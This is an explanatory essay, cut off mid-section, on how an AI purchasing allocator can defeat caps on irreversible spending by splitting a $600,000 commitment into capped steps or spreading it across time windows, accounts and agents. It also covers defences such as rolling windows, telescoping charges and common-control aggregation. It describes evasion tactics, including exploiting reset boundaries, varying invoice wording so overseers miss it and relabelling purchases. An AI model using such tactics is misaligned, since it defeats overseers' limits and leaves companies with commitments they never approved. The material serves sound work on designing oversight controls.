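# Splitting large commitments into small steps to evade caps on irreversible spending

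## Caps on irreversible spending and how splitting defeats them

Companies and public bodies now let AI systems order stock, rent computing capacity, sign up suppliers and move money between projects. The people responsible for such a system usually want to limit the damage one bad decision could do, and an obvious way is to cap how much any single action can irreversibly commit. But a system can stay within the cap on every action and still build up an irreversible commitment that those people would have refused if they had seen it as a whole.

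The *allocator* is the AI or person that decides how to spend resources. Its *irreversible spending* is the part of an outlay that no refund, resale, cancellation or repair can recover. A *per-step cap* limits the irreversible spending of any single action. A *per-period cap* limits total irreversible spending over a period, such as a month, and then resets.

A cap on irreversible spending makes the overseers (the people who answer for the allocator and set its limits) check a decision before the money is lost for good. They can review refundable spending afterwards and reverse it, losing only some time, so the cap leaves the allocator room to try things and withdraw from them. A cap on all spending would be simpler to run, since every payment has a price, but it would treat a refundable deposit the same as a demolition. Ordinary budgeting gives separate reasons to limit the total as well,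 since a firm can run out of cash even when all its money is in refundable deposits.

### Pricing what will not come back

To apply such a cap, someone has to estimate each action's *residual loss*, which is what remains lost after the owner has used every available means of recovery. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), a paper on fleets of AI agents, names three purchases with very different residual losses. Suppose each bill is $40,000. The first purchase is a draft order that the buyer cancels before anything ships, so the residual loss is at most a few minutes of someone's time. The second is an order that has arrived; if the buyer can resell the goods for $30,000, the residual loss is $10,000. The third is a contract at $40,000 a year for ten years with no way out. Its residual loss is $400,000 from the day of signature, even though only one invoice has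 come in, because the buyer cannot avoid the remaining payments.

If *v* is the full sum committed and *r* is the fraction that comes back, the residual loss is *v*(1 − *r*). Here *r* is 1 for the draft, 0.75 for the goods and 0 for the contract. The contract's *v* is all ten years of payments, not just the first invoice. Residual loss measures only what the buyer could not get back after a change of mind, so a wise purchase can still have a high residual loss.

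A cap on the face value of the bill would allow all three purchases if set at $50,000 and block all three if set at $30,000. Mohammadi objects to such caps because they count a cancelled draft the same as a signed contract, so they are safe only when they are too tight to be useful.

How much will be recovered is rarely certain in advance, so the same paper charges an action a high quantile of its possible losses over a fixed horizon rather than the average. In its worked example, purchases recover three quarters of their price on average, so the mean loss is 25 percent, but the account charges 52 percent, a loss that only one purchase in twenty exceeds. When part of the harm is lost data, broken service or legal exposure, and no common unit covers them all, the charge is a list of numbers instead of one.

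A cruder approach sorts actions into two categories. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes a side effect as reversible if the software that runs the agent can restore the single affected object from a recent snapshot without outside help, and as irreversible otherwise. A database transaction with rollback is therefore reversible, but a sent email is not. The test is quick and good enough for deciding which actions should go through a separate procedure. However, it puts the resaleable goods and the ten-year contract in the same category, so it gives an overseer no amounts to add up. Because it is applied to one object at a time, it also misses steps that are harmless individually but cause problems together.

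An allocator that priced its own actions could underprice a final transfer by labeling it refundable. Mohammadi has a trusted program set the prices instead of the AI model. The program uses its own register of action types and charges any action it doesn't recognize at the rate of the most expensive type that might fit. The limit then holds in the register's units, but whether it also holds in real losses depends on how accurate the prices are.

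### A $600,000 facility in twelve payments

Suppose an AI allocator runs purchasing for a company under a per-step cap of $50,000. The plan that scores best on its objective includes a specialized facility that costs $600,000. The builder gives no refunds and nobody would buy the facility second-hand, so the residual loss equals the full price. The allocator's overseers would refuse a request for $600,000, but it is not required to ask. It makes twelve payments of $50,000, each of which passes the cap, and the company ends up with the facility and cannot recover the money.

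*Splitting*, also known as salami-slicing, means dividing one commitment into parts that each pass a limit the whole would fail. In the simplest version, the allocator divides the sum into twelve payments, and each passes the check because it is no more than $50,000. The check doesn't measure *exposure*, the total irreversible commitment built up so far, and a cap on the size of each step doesn't limit the number of steps.

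The early payments also change the later decisions. If the overseers discover the project after the sixth payment, they have already lost $300,000, and half a facility is worth nothing to them. They must then decide whether a whole facility is worth another $300,000, and they might reasonably say yes, even though they would certainly have refused the original proposal.

An overseer who sees the weakness will start adding payments together, and the cap's effectiveness then depends largely on which payments are included. The *accounting boundary* is the set of agents, accounts, projects and dates whose spending enters one total. The allocator can evade a cap on that total by spreading the purchase over periods, accounts or agents that are counted separately. Under a cap of $100,000 a month, it makes two payments a month and finishes in six months. If each of four departmental accounts has its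 own ceiling of $150,000, it draws three payments from each. If every purchasing agent keeps a separate tally, twelve agents make one payment each.

Mohammadi counters splitting across agents by keeping separate accounts for the single agent, its workflow and the owner's whole fleet, and by refusing any action that would overdraw one of them. Splitting across dates is harder to counter. Mohammadi notes that a short accounting window contains a sudden burst of buying, while containing a slow series of purchases requires a long one. But with a long window, once purchases have used up the allowance, ordinary business has to wait for the next window.

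The allocator may also reach the same position through reversible steps whose combined *exit cost* grows. Exit cost is what the company would have to pay at a given moment to abandon a course of action and restore its earlier position. Suppose the allocator rents the facility on a month's notice instead of buying it. It moves in stock that it could move out again. It redirects deliveries, retrains staff, connects the ordering software, and lets the lease on the old warehouse run out, which involves no spending. The company could reverse each step on the day it was taken and lose at most $4,000. Twelve such losses come to $48,000, less than the allowance for a single payment. Yet after the twelfth step, going back would mean finding another warehouse, moving everything and retraining everyone, which might well cost $600,000. At that level the company is in *lock-in*, where continuing is the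 only practical choice.

Dividing a sum and spreading it both produce irreversible payments that a wide enough total would catch. The rented facility does not. Its cost comes from the combination of steps, because the cost of reversing one step depends on which others the allocator has taken since. Even a perfect ledger that recorded the residual loss of each step when it was taken would still total $48,000.

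### Splitting with and without intent

An optimizer can arrive at the twelve payments without trying to trick anyone. In the simplest case, an optimizer scores the available plans and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose paying for the facility at once scores 100, paying in twelve parts scores 99 because of the extra invoices, and the best plan without the facility scores 70. The cap rules out every plan containing a step above $50,000, including the one that scores 100, so the optimizer returns the one that scores 99. It doesn't need a model of the overseers, the purpose of the cap, or what the overseers would say if asked.

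The AI safety literature calls the general pattern "nearest unblocked strategy." The Alignment Forum article of that name argues that when designers forbid one undesirable plan, a system searching for good consequences will tend to choose the most similar plan that the prohibition misses. This argument applies only if the system is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the goal leaves out part of what people care about, and the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the near neighbors of the forbidden plan. Tic-tac-toe fails the last condition, since a designer can check every square and be sure that none substitutes for the center. Purchasing is rich enough because a buyer can split even a fixed sum in too many ways to list, and can also lease instead of buying.

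The article adds that people behave similarly when a law bans a profitable practice, moving to the nearest one the law still technically allows, though it warns that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. It favors listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. For an allocator, this would mean approving kinds of purchase in advance, which is safer but removes much of the reason for having an allocator. None of this shows that any particular system will split its purchases, but it does show that a system could do so even if it intends to comply with the cap or has no intentions at all.

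Deliberate evasion, by contrast, depends on the overseers failing to notice. The allocator varies the wording of its invoices or picks accounts that nobody reconciles, and it would drop these precautions if nobody were watching. Mohammadi describes this case, in which a compromised tool splits one large order into many small ones, each below the cap, or misrepresents the type of action it is taking.

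Honest staging can produce the same twelve payments. A careful buyer often divides a project so that someone can stop it, for example by paying for a survey and reviewing the results before deciding on the foundations. The overseers know the full $600,000 from the start, each stage gives them new information, and the cost of stopping stays tolerable for as long as stopping is supposed to be an option. The ledger shows none of this, so an auditor who had nothing else could not tell whether the payments came from the careful buyer, the evader, or the optimizer that split them without aiming to evade the cap.

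Small payments can add up to a large commitment even when nobody planned to split it. In Mohammadi's running example, fifty purchasing agents watch the same supplier, and a price alert makes it sensible for each of them to buy at once. Every order is within its own cap, but together the agents take on a seven-figure position that no reviewer approved.

A control that responds to exposure is more dependable than one that must first establish a motive. Intent still affects how far people can trust the control's inputs. An indifferent optimizer will get around a running total only if doing so happens to score well, but a deliberate evader will look for a way around it and tamper with the labels, prices and account names used to compute it.

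### Earlier versions of the problem

*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of territorial expansion, traces the salami metaphor to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of having sliced away his rivals' parties piece by piece. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea part of strategic theory. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he begins with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight. No single movement differs enough from the last to be worth a quarrel. In his account, states test one another's commitments the same way, starting with an intrusion too small to provoke a response and gradually enlarging it.

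Schelling was describing opponents who act deliberately and boundaries that are vague. A $50,000 cap is exact, so the allocator knows how large each slice can be. Schelling also observed that "Salami tactics do not always work", since the other side may react sooner than expected, as he thought had happened over Cuba and perhaps Korea. He thought a reputation for occasionally reacting unnecessarily could be somewhat useful. The closest equivalent for a spending cap is an unannounced audit of small payments, which would deter a deliberate evader but not affect an optimizer whose scoring ignores audits.

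In the same year Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell, described the version in which nobody intends the result. His essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), starts with the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow but ran in all weather. Travelers took the car, bus or airplane whenever that was more convenient, so the line stopped covering its costs. It closed in May 1959, to the dismay of those same travelers. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market responds with *X* = 100*x*, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for *X* if asked.

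In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum applied the idea to land use. Between 1950 and 1970, hundreds of conversions of small tracts destroyed almost half the coastal marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Nobody planned the total loss, and nobody with the authority to decide on it was ever asked to. The overseers of the $600,000 facility are in a similar position, because they knew how they would decide on the whole project but no single step required them to do so.

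AI safety research came to the subject through work on side effects, the unwanted changes a system makes while pursuing a narrow goal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposed subtracting a penalty from the system's score for its impact on the world, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) examined the baseline against which to measure that impact. One option compares each action with doing nothing at that step, after the system's earlier actions have had their effect. The earlier actions still count if the designer sums the penalty over all steps, but a cap on each step's penalty would leave them out, and the twelve payments would go through again.

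*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists several ways of losing control of military AI agents, including a series of minor actions, each separately authorized, that together pass a point of no return. The paper proposes giving every action an irreversibility score between 0 and 1 and making the agent pause for a human decision when the total reaches a budget set by the commander. The agent would also have to present its planned sequence of actions in advance and state how much of the budget they would use.

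There are two known defenses. *Cumulative accounting* measures the total exposure after each new step rather than the size of the step, so the payment that takes the facility past the permitted total is rejected even though it is no larger than the earlier ones. *Lookahead* assesses a step by the later steps it would make necessary, likely or impossible. Of the two, only lookahead might catch the old warehouse lease before it runs out.

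## Why a cap on each step does not cap the total

An allocator that takes *N* steps under a per-step cap of *c* can irreversibly spend up to *N* × *c*. With a cap of $50,000, it can pay for the $600,000 facility in twelve steps. The cap does not limit *N*, so an allocator that makes one full payment on each of the year's roughly 250 working days can commit $12.5 million without breaking the cap.

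Suppose overseers would tolerate $200,000 of irreversible spending in a year and expect 250 payments. To guarantee that total with a per-step cap alone, they would have to set the cap at $800, which would block nearly every purchase the company wanted the allocator to make. Even then, the total could exceed $200,000 if the allocator made more than 250 payments. If the company runs several allocators, each with its own cap, the possible total grows in proportion to their number.

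### Allowances that renew

A cap of *B* per period permits a total commitment of *B* × *T* over *T* periods. At $100,000 a month, the allocator can commit $600,000 in six months and $1.2 million in a year. This is still an improvement on a per-step cap, which lets the allocator commit more at any time by taking more steps, because the allocator can't make the months pass faster. But the total keeps growing as long as the allowance renews automatically.

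Calendar periods are also weak at their boundaries. The allocator can make two payments on January 31, wait for the allowance to reset at midnight, and make two more on February 1, spending $200,000, or 2*B*, in two days. If all periods are equally long, 2*B* is the most it can spend in any stretch of that length, because such a stretch can overlap only two periods. Engineers who limit traffic to online services know this problem well. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes it for a program that counts each user's requests and resets the count to zero when a new window starts.

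One remedy is to halve the cap. *Pricing4APIs* (2023), a model of how online services define their usage plans, gives the example of an operator who wants no more than four requests in any second. With fixed one-second windows, the operator has to set the limit at two, because a user could send two requests at the end of one second and two at the start of the next. Similarly, a cap of $50,000 per calendar month would keep the allocator to $100,000 across any month boundary, but in an ordinary month the allocator could spend only half of what its overseers were willing to allow.

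A rolling window avoids this loss. Each time the allocator requests a payment, the software adds it to everything the allocator has spent in the last 30 days and refuses if the sum exceeds *B*. Spending in any 30-day stretch then cannot exceed *B*, because the software approved the last payment in that stretch only after checking that it and all the earlier ones added up to at most *B*.

The rolling window delays the purchase but doesn't prevent it. Under the calendar cap, the allocator can finish fastest by starting on January 31 and spending each new allowance on the first of the month, which completes the purchase on June 1, 121 days later. Under the rolling cap, the allocator makes two payments every 30 days and needs 150 days, which gives the overseers 29 more days.

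A cap on total spending over a time window is less effective if the window starts at the first payment. The sliding window in *Pricing4APIs* works this way, opening with the first request and closing a fixed time later. With such a window and a cap of $100,000 per 30 days, an allocator could pay $50,000 on day 1, $50,000 on day 30, and $100,000 on day 31, when a new window opens. That puts $150,000 into two days. To prevent this, the software has to check the total for the 30 days ending with each new payment.

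Another shortcut is to check the rolling total only at selected moments. *Sliding-Window Quotas in Apache Hadoop YARN* (2026), a paper on software that allocates machines in a computing cluster, describes a case with a quota of 100 units. The sampled check rejected a request whose true peak was 80 units and admitted a larger one whose true peak was 84, though both should have passed. The larger request included a burst that created an extra sampling point, which lowered the estimate from 140 to 84. An optimizer under such a check could get a plan approved by adding spending to it.

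Simultaneous requests can also exceed a cap on the total. If $50,000 of the allowance remains and two requests for $50,000 arrive together, each may be approved against the same balance. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, combines a per-transaction limit with rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. To avoid approving two requests against the same balance, it reserves the amount of each request in every window before checking the next one. However, it keeps separate totals for each agent and each asset, so a second agent or a second currency starts from zero.

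### Charges on the size of a step

A designer can deduct a *charge* for large steps from the allocator's score or budget instead of forbidding them. A larger commitment then needs a larger benefit to justify it. The designer hopes that the allocator will weigh the risk itself, with no sharp limit to stay just under.

If one unit is $50,000, the facility is 12 units. A designer who fears one large mistake more than several small ones might penalize each payment by the square of its size. The penalty for buying the facility is then 12² = 144 in one payment, but only 12 × 1² = 12 in twelve payments of one unit. In general, dividing a purchase of size *x* into *n* equal payments reduces the total penalty from *x*² to *x*²/*n*, so 24 payments of $25,000 would reduce it to 6.

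Deducting the charge from a plan's score can lead the allocator to split a purchase it would otherwise have made at once. In the earlier example, buying the facility at once scored 100, buying it in twelve parts scored 99, and the best plan without it scored 70. Suppose the overseers remove the cap and deduct a quarter of a point for each unit of charge, and the plan without the facility involves no irreversible spending, so it still scores 70. Buying at once now scores 100 − 36 = 64, which is below 70, as the overseers intended. But buying in twelve parts scores 99 − 3 = 96, so the allocator chooses that instead.

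Side-effect penalties that compare each action with inaction at that step can have the same weakness, because they ignore everything the system did earlier, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out. If a designer squared such a penalty to discourage large effects, the system could reduce it by taking smaller steps.

Some charges on the size of a step do resist splitting. They are subadditive, meaning that the charge *f* for a combined purchase never exceeds the sum of the charges for its parts, or *f*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). *Dealer* (2020), a design for a marketplace in machine-learning models, uses this condition to stop buyers from combining several cheap, weak models into a good one for less than the good one's price. A charge equal to the square root of the payment is subadditive, so the charge is about 3.5 for the whole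 facility and 12 for twelve separate units. But then the charge for a $600,000 mistake is only about three and a half times the charge for a $50,000 one, and the allocator can reduce its total charge by bundling unrelated purchases into one payment. A careful buyer would also be charged more for staging a project so that someone can stop it.

A charge *f* favors neither splitting nor bundling only if *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all payment sizes *x* and *y*. The charge on twelve units must then be twelve times the charge on one unit, and the charge on half a unit must be half as much. If the charge also never falls as the payment grows, it must be proportional to size. At 12 per unit, for example, the total charge on the twelve-unit facility is 144 however the allocator divides the payment.

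Economists found a similar result for dividing a bankrupt estate. As *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) recounts, Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that proportional division is the only rule under which creditors never change their total award by merging or splitting claims, provided the rule also meets a few conditions such as treating creditors symmetrically. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the family of rules it studies. Suppose three creditors claim 1, 2 and 3 from an estate of 3. Proportional division gives the largest creditor 1.5, and it would still get 1.5 if it divided its claim equally among three invented creditors. A rule that gives equal awards, with no award larger than its claim, would give the largest creditor 1. If that creditor split its claim in the same way, there would be five claims receiving 0.6 each, and it would collect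 1.8. These results concern money paid out rather than charges, but the same arithmetic determines whether a rule rewards or discourages splitting.

A proportional charge adds the same amount for the twelfth unit as for the first. Some overseers may regard a $600,000 loss as much more than twelve times as bad as a $50,000 loss, perhaps because the larger one would threaten the company, and a proportional charge cannot reflect this.

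### Charging for the change in exposure

They can express it if the charge depends on exposure instead of the size of the payment. When exposure is *E* and the allocator adds *x*, it pays (*E* + *x*)² − *E*². The first unit costs 1² − 0² = 1, the next costs 2² − 1² = 3, and the one after that costs 3² − 2² = 5. The twelfth costs 12² − 11² = 23. Altogether the allocator pays

1 + 3 + 5 + … + 23 = 144,

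the same as for a single payment of 12 units. The sum *telescopes*: each payment adds the square of the new exposure and subtracts the square of the old one, so all the intermediate squares cancel and only 12² − 0² remains. Three payments of four units come to 16 + 48 + 80, which is also 144.

| Rule for the charge | One payment of 12 units | Twelve payments of 1 unit | Twelve payments of 1 unit, six from each of two separate accounts |
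|---|---|---|---|
| Square of each payment's size | 144 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 per unit | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Change in the square of exposure | 144 | 144 | 72 |

Deducting a quarter of a point per unit of charge lowers the score for buying the facility in twelve parts to 99 − 36 = 63, so the optimizer chooses the plan without the facility. The last column shows where the method fails, as explained in the section on separate accounts below.

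Prediction markets used this construction long before anyone applied it to AI agents. In these markets, an automated dealer sells securities that each pay $1 if some event happens. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) describes a dealer that keeps a cost function *C* of all the securities it has sold and charges each trader the change in *C* caused by the trade, so a trader gains nothing by splitting an order.

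The reverse also holds. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010) proves that if a bundle must cost the same however the trader splits the purchase, that requirement alone forces the dealer's prices to come from a cost function. To see why this holds for spending, let *C*(*E*) be the charge for going from zero to *E* in one step. If splitting makes no difference, going to *E* and then on to *E*′ must cost *C*(*E*′) in total, so the second step costs *C*(*E*′) − *C*(*E*). Any charge that is unaffected by splitting must therefore take this form.

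*Characterizing Path-Independent Fees* (2026) checked a related property of automated currency pools by computing the pool's final state after one trade and after the same trade split into *N* equal parts. For fees designed not to depend on the path, the two states differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic, for every *N*.

The formula needs an extra rule if exposure can go down. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026) notes that under a telescoping charge, a trader who buys and then sells back pays *C* and recovers it, so the round trip costs nothing. It credits Othman and Sandholm (2012) with the remedy, an additional fee on the volume traded. Irreversible spending should not come back, but recorded exposure might fall if someone reclassifies a purchase as refundable. If it drops from 12 units to 10, the formula, applied strictly, would pay the allocator 144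 − 100 = 44. The simplest precaution is never to pay out for a reduction. An allocator that lowers its exposure and raises it again will then pay twice for the same units, so the charge again depends on the path, but the error is in the overseers' favor.

### Chen's no-splitting theorem

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that uses a telescoping charge to insure AI agents action by action. Before an agent makes a payment, sends an email or changes a database, software would calculate a toll for the risk. Unless the agent paid the toll from a budget, the software would block the action, replace it with a safer one, such as saving an email as a draft, or refer it to a person.

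Chen adds up exposure inside an "underwriting boundary", which corresponds to the accounting boundary here. One example combines a legal entity, a rolling time window, a category of action and a currency. Within it, Chen chooses a function Φ that is zero at zero exposure and never decreases, and sets the toll for an action that adds Δ*E* at

Φ(*E* + Δ*E*) − Φ(*E*).

The no-splitting theorem states that the tolls for any sequence of actions inside the boundary add up to Φ(final exposure) − Φ(initial exposure), so the total toll is the same however the increase is divided. Chen proves this by writing each toll as Φ at the new exposure minus Φ at the old one. The intermediate terms then cancel, as the squares did above. Φ does not have to be convex. Convexity matters only to a designer who wants each further unit of exposure to carry a higher toll than the last, and the square is one convex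 choice.

The algebra is simple, so the theorem's value depends on whether its assumptions hold in practice. One assumption is that the software can observe every increase in exposure, attribute it to the right boundary, and record it before pricing the next action. Suppose two agents each buy one unit at the same time when exposure is 6. If both read the old figure, each pays 7² − 6² = 13, and together they pay 26 instead of the correct 8² − 6² = 28. The shortfall grows with the number of agents that act before the ledger is updated.

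The other assumption is that expected losses depend only on the agent's cumulative exposure inside the boundary and on some outside circumstances. The agent must not be able to reset those circumstances by splitting an action, opening a new session, relabeling a purchase or working through another agent. Chen admits that this condition "fails by default for naive boundary designs". When it fails, the tolls no longer track the risk, and an agent can lower its total toll by choosing the order of its actions. The rented facility, with its recorded total of only $48,000, is an example.

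The theorem also assumes that exposure can only grow, whereas payments eventually drop out of a rolling window. Suppose the boundary covers 30 days and the allocator makes two payments every 30 days. Exposure returns to zero before each pair, so each pair incurs a charge of 2² = 4, and the charge for the whole facility is 6 × 4 = 24 instead of 144. At a quarter of a point per unit of charge, the patient plan scores 99 − 6 = 93. A total that never expires closes this gap, but if the allocator runs for years, each routine purchase will incur a larger charge than the last. The overseers could start a new total after reviewing the old one, which would at least make each reset a deliberate decision.

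A charge alone doesn't cap the total either. If the facility had scored 150 instead of 100, the optimizer would have bought it despite the 144-unit charge. Chen therefore adds a budget. The software estimates an upper limit for each toll, executes the action only if the remaining budget covers that estimate, and then subtracts the estimate from the budget. If every estimate is a true upper limit, the total toll on executed actions cannot exceed the starting budget. Because the estimates come from data and may be wrong, Chen's guarantee holds with a chosen probability. It limits the tolls, and through them the exposure, but it does not show that the allocator makes better decisions. With a budget of 100, the allocator could make ten payments, reach an exposure of $500,000, and be left with an unfinished facility when the software blocks the eleventh.

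### Separate accounts and common control

The theorem covers only splitting inside one boundary. If the allocator makes six payments from one account and six from another, and the company keeps a separate exposure for each, the total charge is 36 + 36 = 72 instead of 144. In the example, buying through two accounts then scores 99 − 18 = 81, so the optimizer again selects the facility over the plan that scores 70. With *k* accounts that share the purchase equally, the charge falls to 144/*k*. With twelve accounts it is 12, the same as if exposure had never counted.

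The same problem arises in voting systems. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) studies online organizations in which members vote with tokens. Some of them set voting power at the square root of a member's tokens to limit the influence of wealthy members, so that 12 votes cost 144 tokens. But a member who splits 144 tokens evenly among twelve wallets gets about 3.5 votes from each, or almost 42 in all. Splitting tokens evenly among *n* wallets multiplies voting power by √*n*, and a new wallet costs almost nothing. Lalley and Weyl's proof that squared pricing is the best way to weigh votes assumes that each participant has exactly one account.

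Part of the remedy is to stop agents from creating new allowances when they delegate work. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, subtracts whatever one agent gives another from the first agent's budget, so they cannot both spend it. In an early version, an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative amount, but the developers fixed this in the next release. *Token Budgets* (2026) enforces a similar rule through the Rust compiler, which rejects any program that copies a budget. However, any code with access to the function that creates budgets can still issue a new one, so the protection depends on limiting that access to a few trusted files.

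These measures prevent copying but don't connect accounts that began separately. Someone has to add those accounts together, which can greatly reduce how much an attacker gets through. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer got all of it past separate limits on each call, but only $459,000 past a shared ledger.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) examines separate accounts from the insurer's side. The earlier paper treated the company that runs the agent, which Chen calls the operator, as passive, but here the operator tries to pay less. Besides splitting a commitment inside a boundary, the operator can route it through several entities, sessions, action labels or proxy agents, each of which starts with zero exposure.

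Chen proposes common-control aggregation, in which the contract identifies all the accounts that one principal controls, adds their exposures, and charges Φ on the sum. Dividing a given increase differently among the accounts doesn't change the sum, so it doesn't change the toll. The toll on the two accounts of 6 units is then 12² = 144. In case the aggregate tariff is set too low, Chen suggests a variant that charges the larger of the aggregate toll and the sum of the separate tolls.

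In the paper's worked case, a customer-service agent issues $1,000 in refunds. Each account pays no toll on its first $100 and 50 cents on every dollar above that, so the operator opens ten accounts, refunds $100 from each, and pays nothing. Under the aggregate tariff, which adds the accounts together and charges 50 cents on every dollar, the operator pays $500. Of that, $450 comes from adding the accounts together and $50 from removing the free allowance.

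The proof assumes that the contract catches every related account. Chen defines common control so that the operator cannot escape it by relabeling purchases or using proxies. The theorem therefore leaves open how the insurer would discover a shell company or an agent working for the operator under another name. Overseers inside a company have an easier task, since they own the accounts and can list them, but they would still have to watch for commitments that pass through suppliers or contractors whose books they don't see.

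A penalty can partly make up for uncertain detection. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen considers an operator that saves $200 by declaring a more reliable AI model than the one it uses. If the insurer discovers this three times in ten, a penalty of $200/0.3, or about $667, cancels the expected gain. By the same calculation, if hiding an account saves the allocator 144 − 72 = 72 units of charge and the chance of discovery is the same, the penalty would have to be at least 240 units. As that chance falls toward zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit, and no penalty would be large enough if the account could never be found. The penalty also has to be included in the score an AI allocator maximizes, or it will not affect the allocator's choice of plan.

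Chen's proof covers five specified ways of gaming the contract, including one in which an agent's malformed requests fail before the software can price them. It does not cover an operator that manipulates the data the insurer uses to estimate the tolls. Chen has also tested the toll system with live models, but whether the accounting identities hold is a separate question.

### A budget that adds up scores

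The irreversibility budget that Sahoo proposes for military agents is simpler. On its scale, a read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorization to release a weapon scores 1. If ι(*a*) is the score of action *a*, the running total after *t* actions is

*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ),

and the agent needs fresh authorization once this total reaches the commander's limit. Sahoo adapts the idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers train agents under a limit on total cost.

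For groups of agents, Sahoo adds a collective budget on top of the individual ones. In the paper's example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets total 40, so the drones can exhaust the collective budget while each stays within its own. This is the simplest case of common-control aggregation, because the commander already knows which drones belong to the group.

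The budget only adds up scores, so it needs no function Φ and no estimate of how losses grow with exposure, but it also counts the last action before the limit the same way as the first. It would be neutral to splitting if scores were proportional to the money lost. On a scale that stops at 1, though, an unrecoverable payment of $50,000 and one of $600,000 could both score 1. Splitting $600,000 into twelve payments would then use 12 points, while a single payment would use only one, so an allocator would do better to combine purchases than to split them. A per-step cap would prevent this, which is a reason to keep one alongside the budget.

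The timing of the check matters too. Sahoo's agent pauses only once the sum reaches the budget, so an agent at 4.9 out of 5 can still take an action that scores 1 and finish at 5.9. Checking the projected sum before each action, as Chen does with tolls, would avoid the overshoot.

The budget isn't a permanent ceiling, because it can be reauthorized. If a commander renews it four times, the agent can use five times the original amount. Unlike a monthly allowance, the budget renews only when a person approves it, and that person can check the accumulated total first. They may still face the same dilemma as the overseers with the half-built facility.

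Sahoo's budget is an untested proposal. The drone mission is a worked scenario with illustrative numbers, and Sahoo lists calibrating the framework's metrics as future work. Nobody has shown that people would score actions consistently or that a given budget would stop an agent at the right moment.

### What a per-step cap is good for

A per-step cap does limit the damage from a single error. Suppose the allocator misplaces a decimal point and orders $450,000 of stock instead of $45,000. A $50,000 per-step cap would stop the order, but a cumulative cap with $500,000 left would let it through. The per-step cap also needs no record of earlier spending, so it still works when cumulative accounting fails because the ledger is out of date, two agents act at once, or someone has assigned earlier payments to the wrong account.

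It can also give overseers time to detect a problem. If the allocator can make at most *k* payments a day and detection takes *d* days, the irreversible loss before the overseers step in is at most *k* × *d* × *c*. At one payment a day and a three-day delay, that is $150,000. The company can still refuse the remaining nine payments, but the builder keeps the first three.

This works only if something limits *k*. A per-step cap alone does not stop an AI system from sending twelve payments in a minute. With a rolling cap of $100,000 in any 30 days, overseers who review the ledger every week will see the facility before the company has spent more than $100,000 on it.

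## How steps that can each be undone add up to one that cannot

If every step in a chain has an exact inverse, the company can undo the whole chain, whatever its length, by reversing the last step first and working back to the beginning. The rented facility took twelve steps, each of which the company could have reversed for $4,000 on the day it was taken, yet leaving the facility afterwards cost $600,000.

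The argument holds only if the company can afford all the reversals together, each reversal is still available when its turn comes and restores the earlier position exactly, and nobody else has acted in the meantime. In ordinary purchasing, any of these conditions can fail.

### What it costs to undo a chain

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have mostly treated reversibility as a yes-or-no matter. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) instead measures the cost of undoing an action. An action is *k-bounded reversible* if the agent can return to its earlier state at a cost of at most *k*. Because actions can have several outcomes, the bound has two versions. The weak bound uses the lowest-cost route back from each outcome, even if that route needs luck. The strong bound requires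 a plan that returns the agent whatever happens, and uses the most that this plan could cost.

Their example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except that returning a shipped item costs 10. When the agent tries to add an item to its cart, either the item goes in and the agent can remove it, or the item sells out and the agent can search again. One action is enough in both cases, so the strong bound is 1. Now suppose the agent places an order and wants to get back to having the item in its cart. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels, searches and adds the item again, for a cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it instead of canceling, which brings the cost to 12. But there is no strong bound, because the item may sell out every time the agent tries to add it.

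These bounds are for single actions. When Canonaco and colleagues combine ways of undoing one action from different starting positions, the combined bound is the larger of the separate bounds. In a chain, the costs add up. If undoing step *i* costs at most *k*ᵢ and restores the previous position exactly, undoing *n* steps costs at most

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ.

If each step can cost up to *k* to reverse, the cost of reversing *n* steps can reach *n* × *k*, just as total spending can under a per-step cap. At $4,000 each, reversing two hundred steps would cost $800,000, even though each step would still be cheap to reverse. A limit that only usually holds gives less protection, because every reversal has to work. If each step had a nine in ten chance of being cheap to reverse, independently of the others, all of the steps in a series of twelve would be cheap to reverse only 28 percent of the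 time.

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found a way to undo 900 of them. Only 383 of those were guaranteed to be undone within a limited number of steps. Another 506 could be undone eventually, but the agent might have to repeat a loop any number of times first. All but two of the 506 came from a single problem, and the search considered only some of the possible ways to undo an action, so the proportions do not carry over to purchasing. The results still show that an action can be labeled "reversible" even when there is no limit on how many steps it might take to undo.

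### How the way back gets worse

The costs of reversing the steps add up to only $48,000 of the rented facility's $600,000 exit cost. The rest comes from things that change after a step is complete.

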